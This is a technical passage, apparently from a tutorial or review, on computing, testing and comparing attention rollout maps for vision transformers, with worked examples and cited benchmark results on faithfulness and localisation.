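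The effect is larger in a deep network. Multiplying out the twelve factors gives paths that take an attention step in some layers and skip the others. At equal weights, a path takes six attention steps on average, and paths with exactly one step make up 0.3% of the total weight. At a residual share of 0.8, the average is 2.4 steps and single-step paths make up 21%. Each single-step path uses one layer's raw attention from the class token, so a heavier residual term moves the map towards an average of the twelve raw maps. With no residual term, repeated multiplication tends to make the rows of the product alike, so the class token's map differs little from any other token's.

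*ViT-Based Face Diagnosis Images Analysis for Schizophrenia Detection* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives a rollout formula that omits the identity term and divides each attention matrix by a sum over the index i. If i numbers the rows, as it usually does, this makes the columns sum to 1 and removes the differences in how much attention each token receives. The code used to make the maps may have differed from the printed formula, but both choices could well affect the study's ranking of facial regions by importance, which puts the eyes first and the nose last.

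No fixed residual share matches the balance that Raghu and colleagues measured in vision transformers. For language models, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compared the lengths of the vectors that each part of the attention block contributes. It found that mixing between tokens had less effect than researchers had assumed, which supports giving the residual connection more weight. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) used rollout to combine contributions measured this way across layers, and reported closer agreement with gradient-based scores than earlier methods. These results come from text, so they do not establish what residual share to use for images. A sensible check is to draw the map at several residual shares and see whether the patches of interest stay bright.

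### Which layers to include

InterpretDL and Towhee both let the user choose a starting layer, and *SkipPLUS* argues for leaving out the first few layers when combining attributions. Skipping layers assumes that each token entering the starting layer still represents its own patch. Ghiasi and colleagues found that patches keep much of their own content until late in the network, which makes this assumption more reasonable, but the map still leaves out any information the early layers moved between tokens. In the four-token example, starting at the second layer reproduces that layer's raw attention map.

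In any network, when only one layer is left, adding the identity matrix changes only the class token's weight on itself, which the map leaves out. For example, the loop in the Hugging Face file starts at the twelfth layer, so with a 12-layer model it returns the last layer's attention, after any discarding. The file's class is called `VITAttentionGradRollout`, but the code doesn't compute gradients.

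### Enlarging, scaling and colouring

Display settings change how the map looks but not the patch shares themselves. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) uses a colour scale from zero to the largest attention value. Zero is a meaningful bottom for the scale because attention weights cannot be negative. In the original four-token example, dividing by the maximum gives 1 for a, 0.72 for d and 0.52 for b, so b no longer looks negligible, as it did under minimum-to-maximum scaling.

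Minimum-to-maximum scaling and dividing by the maximum both give the brightest patch in every image a value of 1. With 196 patches, an even spread would give each patch 0.51%. If the true shares ranged only from 0.50% to 0.52%, minimum-to-maximum scaling would stretch them over the full range of colours. Dividing by the maximum would leave the map almost uniformly bright, which more accurately shows that the shares are nearly equal. To compare images, it is better to plot the unscaled shares with the same colour limits.

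PnPXAI offers bilinear and bicubic interpolation. Bicubic can overshoot near sharp changes and produce values outside the original range, including negative ones. Enlarging each patch as a plain square avoids this and keeps the true resolution visible. Opacity also affects how strong the map looks. The Hugging Face file gives the colours 60% of the blend and Liu and colleagues give them 50%, so the same shares look stronger in the Hugging Face version.

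### Getting the weights out of the model

How to switch off fused attention depends on the library. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` selects a routine that stores the weights, and `output_attentions=True` returns them. In timm, the library of image models that vit-explain was written for, setting `fused_attn` to `False` in each attention module has the same effect. Without this change, vit-explain's hooks may catch nothing, because they run on a dropout step that the fused routine bypasses. PyTorch's own attention module can return weights, but it averages them across heads unless the user sets `average_attn_weights=False`, and the maximum or minimum across heads can't be computed from that average.

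Another solution is to recompute the weights. The hook in the Hugging Face file takes the input to each attention module, recalculates the queries and keys, and applies the softmax. This works whichever routine the model uses, but the hook's calculation has to match the model's. For example, some models normalise their queries and keys, and a hook that omits this step will return different weights from those the model used.

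Some networks never form an attention matrix. Ahmad, Lashari and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification*, use linear attention, which applies one softmax to the queries and another to the keys, then multiplies the keys by the values before bringing in the queries. If Q̃ and K̃ are the queries and keys after their softmaxes, the product Q̃K̃ᵀ would serve as the missing matrix. Its entries are positive and its rows sum to 1, because each row of Q̃ and each column of K̃ does. Computing it for this model's 49 tokens takes very little computation.

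### Models with other tokens or windows

The model of Ahmad and colleagues also has no class token. When a classifier averages all the final tokens, the average of all the rows of R replaces the class token's row.

Rollout takes more work for windowed models such as Swin. To compute it across all of Swin's layers, a program would have to place each window's attention weights in a large matrix with zeros elsewhere, track the windows as they shift from layer to layer, and account for the points where the network merges neighbouring patches.

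Merging also makes the attention matrices differ in size between layers, as in multiscale transformers. Towhee stretches the smaller matrices to the size of the largest one, but it does this along the flattened list of tokens rather than over the two-dimensional grid, so a value can end up over the wrong part of the image. Maps from such models need to be checked to make sure that known positions still line up.

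Some models add register tokens, which have no image content, to the patch tokens. Registers have to stay in the matrices during the multiplication, because information can pass from a patch to a register and on to the class token. The program then has to drop them from the class token's row. A model with four registers and 196 patches has 201 tokens, including the class token. If the code drops only the class token, 200 values remain, and reshaping them into a 14 by 14 grid fails with an error.

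Dropping the wrong four numbers is worse because it causes no error. Many models place the registers directly after the class token. If a program removes the last four numbers instead of the registers, the registers fill the first four squares of the map and the remaining patch values shift four places along. Registers often receive a lot of attention, so the map can look as if the model concentrates on the top-left corner of the image.

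### What to report

To let others reproduce a rollout map, a paper should state:

- the model, its patch size and input resolution, and any tokens besides the patches
- the software and version, and how it obtained the attention weights
- how it combined the heads
- the discard ratio, if any, and whether the cut applied to each row or to the whole matrix
- the weight of the residual term, and whether the code rescaled the rows afterwards
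- the layers included and the order of multiplication
- which row of the product the map shows, or which rows it averages
- the interpolation method, the scaling, the colour limits and the opacity of the overlay

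## Testing whether the map shows what the model used

Reporting the settings lets others reproduce a map, but a reproducible map may still mark patches that had little effect on the model's answer. Suppose a classifier recognises fishing boats mainly by the water around them. An accurate map would highlight the water, though most people would think it looked wrong. They would more readily accept a map that highlights the boat, and so miss the classifier's reliance on the water.

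Researchers call a map faithful to the degree that it marks the regions the output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it marks what people expect. The retinal specialists who approved of rollout maps were judging plausibility. Looking at more maps can't establish faithfulness, which depends on what the model does when the image changes.

### Deleting and inserting patches

A deletion test blanks out the patches of an image a few at a time until none are left, starting with those that have the largest share in the map. After each step, the model runs on the image again, and the test records the probability of the class predicted for the intact image. Plotting this probability against the fraction of patches removed gives a curve. If the map ranks the important patches first, the curve falls early and the area under it is small.

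Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the intact image, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the patches. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.28. If removing patches in random order gives 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the area is 0.61. The comparison with random order matters because a model whose probability drops sharply whenever a few patches are removed will give a small area for any map.

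An insertion test begins with a blank image and adds the brightest patches first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Another version deletes the dimmest patches first, and the model should keep its answer for as long as possible. Some studies plot accuracy over a whole dataset instead of the probability for each image.

Deletion tests commonly replace a deleted patch with black, an average colour, or a blurred copy of the original. All of these can produce images unlike any the model saw in training, so part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the image and not from the loss of evidence. Transformers can instead run without the tokens of the deleted patches, while the remaining tokens keep their original positional embeddings, as in *SkipPLUS*.

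These tests have two limits even when the replacement is harmless. They use only the order of the patches, so a map that gives two patches 60% and 40% gets the same score as one that gives them 51% and 49%. They can also miss redundant evidence. If either of two patches is enough for the model to recognise a dog, removing one changes little, although the model uses both.

### The original evidence, from text

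Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on their six-layer verb model with 2,000 test sentences. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct verb form changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the attention from the class token, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. As a second measure of each word's importance, they used input gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly. They also made the gradient comparison on 100 samples with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative.

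| Method | verb model, word deletion, layer 1 | verb model, word deletion, layer 6 | verb model, gradients, layer 6 | DistilBERT, gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow agreed with word deletion much better than raw attention did. This is the main evidence for rollout in the paper that introduced it. When the comparison was with gradients, rollout's lead over raw attention was much smaller, and flow agreed better than both. The correlations also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39 in these last-layer results for the verb model.

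Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout over all six layers. It fell to 0.10 in the second layer and was slightly negative in the third and fourth. First-layer weights apply to words before attention has mixed them, so they don't have the problem rollout is meant to solve. On this task, the experiment shows that rollout is better than reading the last layer, but it gives little evidence that combining all the layers is necessary.

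The correlations in the first column, 0.69 and 0.32, are also odd, because with one layer, rollout differs from raw attention only in the class token's weight on itself. The ranking therefore probably included the class token, which heat maps leave out. If it had included only the words, raw attention and rollout should have scored the same in that layer, and their scores in later layers might also have been different.

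The DistilBERT results give reason not to generalise from the verb model. No method's correlation exceeded 0.14 in any reported layer, and the differences between methods are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.2 across samples. These correlations are with gradients only, so they don't measure how well the methods would have predicted the effect of deleting words from DistilBERT's input.

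Chefer and colleagues object that these tests judged relevance only by the network's own behaviour and compared rollout only with raw attention. The second objection seems stronger to me, because a test of faithfulness has to use the network's behaviour, but raw attention in the last layer is fairly easy to beat.

### Tests on images against class-specific methods

Chefer and colleagues developed a competing method, which later papers call Transformer Attribution. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a total relevance of 1 on the score of one chosen class and passes it back through the network. At each step it divides the relevance among the inputs according to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. For each layer, the method then computes

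B = I + mean over heads of (G × S)⁺

Here S holds the relevance of a head's attention weights, and G holds the gradients of the class score with respect to those weights. The multiplication is entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so an attention weight counts only if increasing it would raise the score of the chosen class. The method multiplies the B matrices of all layers together, as rollout does with its own matrices.

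LRP needs special code for every type of layer. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf later replaced S with the attention weights. This version, often called GenAtt, needs only the attention matrices and their gradients. Both methods require a backward pass through the network, which rollout does not.

They tested the methods on ViT-Base with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. For the first paper, they also compared the maps with hand-made outlines of objects in 4,276 ImageNet images. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels that the map correctly labels as object or background. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the map and the true region, divided by the total area they cover,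 here averaged and given as a percentage.

| Method | brightest removed first (lower is better) | dimmest removed first (higher is better) | pixel accuracy | mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 40.82 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 61.95 |
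| GenAtt | 17.32 | 54.61 | – | – |

Grad-CAM, an older method for convolutional networks, weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the class token's attention in the last layer of the vision transformer.

Rollout beat raw attention on every measure in the table and lost to both new methods wherever they were tested. When the pixels with the lowest scores on the map were removed first, rollout was only about one point behind Transformer Attribution. It seems to be fairly good at finding regions the model doesn't need, and less good at ranking the most important regions.

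A further experiment suggests that information about the class accounts for most of the improvement. When Chefer and colleagues applied their method to the last layer alone, without multiplying any layers together, it scored 18.01 with the brightest pixels removed first and had a mean IoU of 59.93, both better than rollout. With the dimmest pixels removed first, it scored 52.43, slightly worse than rollout. Combining the layers also helped, but less than using information about which attention weights affected the class score.

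Rollout doesn't always beat raw attention. Chefer and colleagues tested VisualBERT, which answers questions about images and processes words and image regions together with ordinary self-attention. On 10,000 questions, removing image regions starting with the brightest gave an area of 58.41 for rollout, 50.85 for last-layer raw attention and 49.90 for GenAtt (lower is better). Removing words gave the same order. On DETR, an object detector, rollout's average precision for outlining objects was only 0.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 13.1 for GenAtt. The DETR result is weaker evidence about classifiers, because DETR has separate attention from detections to image regions, and Chefer and colleagues had to extend rollout to include it.

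### Localisation against object masks

Comparing a map with an object's outline takes little compute because it needs no further runs of the model. But it measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the object and nothing else. The result also depends heavily on the method used to turn the map into a region.

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, compared rollout and Transformer Attribution on ViT-Base, using ImageNet images that the model classified correctly. They scaled each map from 0 to 1, kept values above 0.5, and compared the result with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Their own method takes the class token's attention scores before the softmax and applies a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies these values by the positive gradients of the class score and sums the results over all heads and layers.

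| Measure on ImageNet | Attention rollout | Transformer Attribution | Attention Guided CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU with the object box | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.174 | 0.161 |
| Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | 0.474 | 0.514 | 0.530 |

Precision is the share of the marked area inside the box, and recall is the share of the box that the map marks. Rollout overlapped with the boxes considerably better than Transformer Attribution did but performed worse in both removal tests. In Chefer and colleagues' earlier results, rollout performed worse on overlap as well.

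The choice of threshold could explain much of this reversal. Chefer and colleagues kept every pixel above the map's average value, whereas Leem and Seo kept those above the midpoint of its range. For example, suppose an object covers 41 of 196 patches. One of them has 5% of the map's total, the other 40 have 1.5% each, and the background patches divide the remaining 35% equally. The average is 0.51%, so the first rule marks the whole object and gives a perfect IoU. The midpoint is about 2.6%, so the second rule marks a single patch and gives an IoU of 1/41, or 0.02. A method that concentrates on a small distinctive part of the object, as Leem and Seo found for Transformer Attribution, will do badly under the second rule even if it ranks the patches accurately.

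Unlike outlines, boxes also include background in their corners. For these reasons, a localisation score should be reported with its threshold and annotation type. *SkipPLUS* uses average precision, which avoids choosing a single threshold because it depends only on the ranking of the pixels.

### Why rollout gives the same map for every class

A vision transformer computes all its attention matrices before the classifier multiplies the final class token by a different set of learned weights for each class. Rollout stops at the class token, so for a given image it produces the same map for every class.

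Suppose the final class token holds equal amounts of information from a patch showing a cat and a patch showing a dog. The cat patch adds 4 to the "cat" score and the dog patch subtracts 1, for a total of 3. For the "dog" score, the cat patch subtracts 1 and the dog patch adds 3. Rollout gives each patch 50% for both classes. This may accurately describe how the information mixed, but the bright dog patch misleads someone who wants to know why the model answered "cat", because removing that patch would raise the "cat" score from 3 to 4.

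The problem shows up in photographs with several objects. Leem and Seo measured a precision of 0.58 for rollout on Pascal VOC images with a single class label, and 0.31 on images with more than one. The precision of Transformer Attribution also fell, from 0.77 to 0.55, so the images with several classes are probably harder for other reasons as well. Rollout's IoU was slightly higher than Transformer Attribution's on the single-class images and lower on the others.

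Class-insensitivity is also a problem when explaining a mistake, which usually requires knowing what favoured the wrong class over the right one. In a medical task with two answers, a rollout map can't distinguish a patch that suggests disease from one that suggests health. Class-insensitivity matters less for a picture of one object on a plain background, or when the question is only which areas contributed to the class token. It also matters less for a network trained without class labels, which may have no classes to distinguish.

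A map computed from a class score isn't necessarily specific to that class. Chefer and colleagues repeated their removal tests with maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. Transformer Attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 with the brightest pixels removed first, and from 54.16 to 55.04 with the dimmest removed first. Ordinary LRP went from 41.94 to 41.93 in the first test and stayed at 43.49 in the second. Any method can be checked by drawing maps for two classes on an image that contains both. If the two maps are almost the same, they don't help explain a choice between those classes.

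The class also affects how to read a removal test. Leem and Seo used the correct class throughout, so methods that take a class as input could produce a map for the score being tested, while rollout could not. This comparison is fair if the purpose is to explain a particular class, but it puts rollout at a disadvantage if the purpose is to find what contributed to the class token in general.

### Newer models and modified rollouts

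Most of the figures above come from one network, ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. *SkipPLUS* compared methods on three others: a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, a larger model called EVA Large, and a ViT-Base trained to find abnormalities in bone X-rays. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 X-rays, and measured accuracy and the probability of the correct class during deletion and insertion.

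Most methods that combine layers by rollout did worse than the best methods designed for vision transformers. *SkipPLUS* attributes this partly to vanishing attributions, where the product of many small numbers is close to zero. ALTI-Rollout, which replaces attention weights with estimates of each token's contribution, gave nearly empty maps on ViT-Base and scored below a random order, but it was competitive on EVA Large. Ordinary attention rollout can't fail in exactly this way because its rows always sum to 1, but it can still spread the weight across tokens so evenly that their ranking depends on tiny differences.

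The proposed remedy is to compute a map from each starting layer to the output and add the maps together. SkipPLUS, the version that gives the paper its title, uses only starting layers in the second half of the network. Combined with DecompX, a method that follows the contributions of tokens through the whole network, it gave the best results in every test except insertion on EVA Large, where it was close to the best.

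The ranking of methods changed from one model to another. GenAtt, the strongest earlier method, did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large, although Grad-CAM had been far worse than both Chefer methods on ViT-Base. A method that does well on one vision transformer may not do well on another, even if both are classifiers with the same kind of attention.

A random order did surprisingly well at insertion, because these models can often recognise an image from a random selection of its patches. It did badly at deletion, where the aim is to change the answer by removing as little as possible. *SkipPLUS* found that methods that did better at deletion tended to do worse at insertion and to match object outlines better. A paper that reports only one of these tests may therefore make its method look better than it is.

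Other methods stay closer to the original rollout. *GMAR* uses gradients to weight each head in the rollout. This makes the map depend on the class, but one weight for a whole head is cruder than a gradient for every attention weight, since the same head can attend to both the cat and the dog. Running deletion and insertion tests with and without the statistical filter in *There is More to Attention* can help show whether the filter removes only noise or also weights that mattered to the model.

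### The case for rollout as a direct readout

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* makes the strongest recent argument for rollout. It proposes the native-readout hypothesis, which is that a map is more likely to be faithful if it uses the same operations the model uses to pass information to its output. In a vision transformer, attention matrices pass that information, while Grad-CAM has to reconstruct importance from gradients.

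The main experiment used maps of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. Each map is a grid of working and defective chips, and the task is to sort it into one of nine classes by its defect pattern. The experiment applied rollout to a small vision transformer with 4-pixel patches, and Grad-CAM to two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer. The test zeroed pixels in order of brightness on 594 samples per model type, across three training runs.

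Rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the three models with Grad-CAM. Its insertion area was 0.693, compared with 0.480 to 0.534. The vision transformer was the least accurate of the four classifiers. Rollout's lead was about the same on 140 samples that all four classified correctly, so the difference in accuracy probably does not explain the result.

Comparing maps from different networks is risky, because one network may be more sensitive to missing pixels. Removing pixels in random order gave 0.480 for the vision transformer and 0.498 and 0.508 for the two convolutional networks, so the networks were about equally sensitive. Comparing maps within the vision transformer is more convincing still. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on it, no better than random, and the last layer's raw attention scored 0.367. Combining all the layers therefore made a large difference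 on this task.

However, RISE did better than rollout. It treats the model as a black box, covering random parts of the image 4,000 times and averaging the masks, with more weight on those that left the class probability high. On the vision transformer, its deletion area was 0.093, compared with 0.221 for rollout in the same training run. RISE has an advantage in this test because it finds important regions by hiding parts of the image, much as the test does. It also needs 4,000 runs of the model, while rollout needs one. Still, the result shows that reading the attention matrices directly does not guarantee finding the pixels that matter most.

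The other difficulty is that the ranking of the models depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. When the test blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the area for rollout rose to 0.693, and only Swin with Grad-CAM did worse, at 0.700. One of the convolutional networks was best, at 0.559. Zero is the background value in a wafer map, so setting pixels to zero removes a defect completely, whereas blurring a compact cluster may leave enough of it to recognise. Zero is probably the better choice for this dataset. An ordinary photograph has no such background value, so the case for any one replacement is weaker.

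A second experiment used MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. Its models had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the test covered 200 images of defective objects and a single training run.

| Model and method on MVTec AD | deletion area (lower is better) | IoU with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.656 | 0.116 |
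| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.133 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.141 |

Rollout matched the defects best but had the worst deletion area. An engineer judging the maps by eye would probably prefer rollout, although its pixel ranking poorly predicted which pixels changed the vision transformer's answer. The vision transformer was the least accurate model on this task, and the models differed in other ways, so the data can't show why the ranking of methods reversed between the two measures. But RISE beat rollout at deletion on the same vision transformer while matching the defects less than half as well, so the two measures can disagree even on a single model.

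In both the audit and the tests by Chefer and colleagues, Grad-CAM worked poorly on a standard vision transformer, and rollout was better than last-layer attention. The audit didn't test Transformer Attribution or GenAtt, so it gives no reason to prefer rollout to them. At most, it supports using rollout as a low-compute first map for a vision transformer, with RISE and a random order as checks on a sample of images.

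### Randomising the model's weights

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the image. It replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, usually starting at the classifier and working back towards the input, and redraws the map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing much of what the model learned in the randomized parts.

We can work out some of the results for rollout without running anything. Randomising the classifier leaves the map unchanged, even though the model's answers are now worthless. For the same reason, a rollout map can't show what a new classifier has learned on top of a frozen transformer. Randomising the last layer's feed-forward network, or the matrices that produce that layer's values and output, also leaves the map unchanged.

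The map starts to change when the test reaches the last layer's queries and keys, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the random weights make attention in that layer almost uniform. With the usual equal split, half of the class token's new row comes from its own rollout over the first eleven layers, and the other half is the average of all the tokens' rows. Any pattern the class token had built up by layer 11 will remain visible, at lower contrast.

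If attention becomes uniform in every layer, every patch gets an equal share and the map should be flat. Min-max scaling can hide this, so it is safer to compare the unscaled shares or to calculate the rank correlation between the patches' shares before and after the change.

Passing this test shows only that the map depends on something the model learned. The output may still depend on patches the map doesn't highlight. A failure is more informative, but rollout always fails at the classifier because it doesn't include the class score. Rollout can show how the transformer mixes information on the way to the class token, but any conclusion about the final decision requires a deletion test or a method that includes the class score.

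### What agreement with people shows

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* trained a model to bring its rollout maps closer to human attention. The human data covered 10,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, and came from mouse movements and clicks as a stand-in for eye-tracking. Training minimised the sum of the difference between the rollout map and the human map and the difference between the model's final class token and that of the original model. The second difference was included to help preserve the model's answers.

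The agreement improved on all five of the study's measures and on every validation image. A control model, trained with the same human maps assigned to the wrong images, improved less. The trained model's maps must therefore reflect something about where people look in particular images, beyond a general habit such as looking at the centre. The original model's maps were biased towards large objects, while the trained model's maps were biased towards small ones, as people are. Both biases were very small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

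Accuracy stayed practically the same on ImageNet, on distorted copies of its images, and on a separate set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. The study presents this as human-like attention without a loss of accuracy. But if the maps can move towards human attention while the final class token and the accuracy hardly change, the answers may still depend on the same parts of the image as before, so the maps may not be faithful.

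The training procedure makes this possible because it changed all the weights in the attention modules, about a third of the network, including the matrices that produce the values. The network could therefore give a patch more attention while reducing what that patch passes on. Rollout would reflect only the increase in attention. There is no evidence that this happened, but a higher agreement score would not rule it out.

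Agreement between the maps and human judgment is still worth measuring if people will read the maps. Maps that consistently differ from experts' judgments may reveal a classifier that relies on the background, or a fault in the code. But agreement is weak evidence that the model uses the highlighted regions, and weaker still when the model was trained directly to produce that agreement.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* reports no deletion or insertion test, but one would be easy to add. A deletion test would take the patches in each image that became brighter through training and remove them from the input to both the original model and the trained one. If training made the model depend more on those patches, removing them should lower the trained model's confidence more than the original's, and more than removing an equal number of random patches does.

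## Averaging maps over a dataset and comparing datasets

A single rollout map can't show whether a patch is bright because of what the image contains or because the model attends strongly to that position in every image. Papers usually print only a few maps. *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning* (2026), for example, compares training methods by rollout on representative examples from sets of photographs, and reports that one method's maps frequently look more concentrated on the relevant regions. Readers can't tell from a few examples how often this happens. Averaging the maps over a whole dataset avoids having to choose examples and reveals any positions the model tends to attend to regardless of the image.

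### Computing the average

First fix all the settings that affect the map. Then compute one map per image, as patch shares that sum to 1. If p_t(j) is the share of patch j in image t, its average over T images is

m(j) = (p₁(j) + p₂(j) + … + p_T(j)) / T

The averages again sum to 1. A patch's enrichment is its average multiplied by the number of patches, and it shows how far the patch departs from an even spread. A corner patch with 2% of the total on a 14 by 14 grid has an enrichment of 0.02 × 196 ≈ 3.9. For a set of patches, enrichment is the set's share of the total divided by its share of the patches.

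Min-max scaling should come after averaging. Suppose two images have four patches each, with shares of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.24, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27). The averages for the first and last patches are 0.61 and 0.14. If we first scale each map to run from 0 to 1, both patches average 0.5, because the small differences in the second image now count as much as the large ones in the first.

The individual maps are worth saving along with their average. They take up only about 39 megabytes for 50,000 images with 196 patches each, and the average alone doesn't show how a patch's share varies between images. An average share of 2% could mean 2% in every image, or 20% in a tenth of them and 0% in the rest. The median share, or the proportion of images in which the patch is the brightest, distinguishes these cases.

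### What an average reveals and what it hides

Averaging preserves patterns that stay in the same place from image to image and blurs those that move. Suppose each image has four patches, and a model always gives 70% of its attention to the patch containing a dog and 10% to each of the other three. If the dog appears equally often in all four positions, every patch averages 25%, the same as for a model that always spreads its attention evenly.

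Entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, can tell these models apart. Scaled so that an even spread scores 1, it is

E(p) = −Σ_j p(j) ln p(j) / ln N

where N is the number of patches. For the model that follows the dog, each map has an entropy of 0.68 but the average map has an entropy of 1. For the model that ignores the dog, both values are 1. A large gap between the mean entropy of the individual maps and the entropy of their average means that attention moves from image to image. The gap does not show whether it moves to the right places.

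Both kinds of attention can occur in the same model. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) trained a transformer to predict activity in different areas of the human brain from the image a person was viewing. For an early visual area, attention fell on the same location in every image regardless of content, while for an area that responds to bodies, it followed the content. Averaging over images would describe the fixed pattern well but largely erase the content-dependent one.

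In ordinary image classifiers, part of the attention pattern is also stable across images. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) examined several sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and found that attention in the later layers concentrates on a few columns of the matrix across different ImageNet validation images. It also added a learned bias to the attention scores and found that the bias approximated the average score each token receives, regardless of the image. These results come from raw attention matrices, but a column with high attention in many layers will probably appear in the rollout average too.

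When attention follows objects, averaging by type of object can be more informative than averaging by position. *Data-efficient image transformer for landscape character classification and visual comfort prediction* did this for pictures of hospital grounds. It computed rollout maps, had people outline vegetation, water, buildings and other elements in a subset of the images, and measured how much attention each element received. Large elements receive more attention even in a flat map, so the totals are easier to interpret as enrichment relative to area.

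### Comparing two averages

Subtracting one average map from the other, patch by patch, shows where two datasets or models differ. The colour scale should be centred on zero and have equal limits in both directions. A single number is often useful as well, and Carrasco, González-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation*, used four common ones to compare attention with human gaze:

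- Pearson correlation measures whether the same patches are above and below average in both maps, from −1 to 1.
- Similarity, or overlap, takes the smaller of the two shares at each patch and adds them up. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ_j p(j) ln(p(j)/q(j)), where p is the reference map and q the other. It is 0 for identical maps and changes if p and q switch roles.
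- The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and local structure, as a measure of how alike two pictures look.

The divergence becomes infinite if q is zero at a patch where p is not. Min-max scaling always creates such a zero, which is another reason to use unscaled shares.

Correlation is popular because it is easy to interpret, but a single bright patch can dominate it. Suppose two datasets have average maps of (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20). Their correlation is 0.92, which looks like close agreement, but the first cell accounts for 77% of the sum in the numerator of the correlation. If we drop that cell and rescale the rest, the maps become (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.17, 0.67), with a correlation of −0.5.

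| Measure | all four cells | without the first cell |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.92 | −0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Overlap | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.21 | 0.69 |

If the first cell is a corner that the model favours in every image, the high correlation reflects the model more than the datasets. The same can happen on a realistic grid. If two 14 by 14 maps both have an enrichment of 7 at the same corner patch, and their other 195 patches vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, their correlation will be about 0.82 even though they agree only at the corner. Rank correlation is much safer here because one extreme value counts as only one of 196 ranks.

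It is sensible to report every measure with and without the patches that are bright in both maps, choosing those patches by a rule that doesn't depend on the result. This shows how much of the agreement depends on them, without assuming that they are artefacts.

If two models have processed the same images, we can also compute the distance between their maps for each image and average the distances. This can detect differences that disappear in the average maps, such as when one model's attention follows the dog while the other's is spread evenly. Carrasco and colleagues used this approach to compare human gaze with a vision transformer trained without labels. They recorded where 30 people looked on pictures of 20 handcrafted bags and jars, and compared each person's gaze map with the attention of the 12 heads in the model's last layer. Head 12 was closest to the human gaze on average, but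 its lead over the other heads was statistically significant on only two of the four measures.

The match also depended on how much they blurred the gaze points, and it was closest at moderate blur. Anyone comparing maps should therefore fix the amount of blur beforehand. They calculated 1,152,000 distances by varying the blur, the head and the measure, but the evidence comes from only 30 people and 20 objects.

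### How certain the difference is

Two random halves of one dataset will have slightly different average maps, so a difference between datasets needs a measure of uncertainty. Bootstrapping is a simple way to get one. Each repetition draws as many images from each dataset as it contains, at random and with replacement, then recomputes the two average maps and records the difference between them. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences gives an approximate confidence interval for each patch, or for any summary such as border enrichment.

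Resampling should use whole images, because the patches of one map are not independent. If a dataset has several photographs of the same scene or patient, resampling scenes or patients is better. When two models have processed the same images, each draw should keep both maps of an image together. This usually gives a narrower interval for the difference between the models, since variation between images affects both.

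Testing each of the 196 patches at a 5% threshold would produce about ten positive results by chance even if the datasets didn't differ. It is also misleading to find the patch with the largest difference and then test it on the same images as though it had been chosen in advance.

*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) demonstrated a similar error on brain scans. The attention map determined which region was tested. A standard test, which did not correct for this selection, gave small p-values even for scans without tumours. A test that corrected for it gave large p-values for those scans and small ones for scans with tumours. For average maps, one solution is to choose the region of interest on half the images and test it on the other half.

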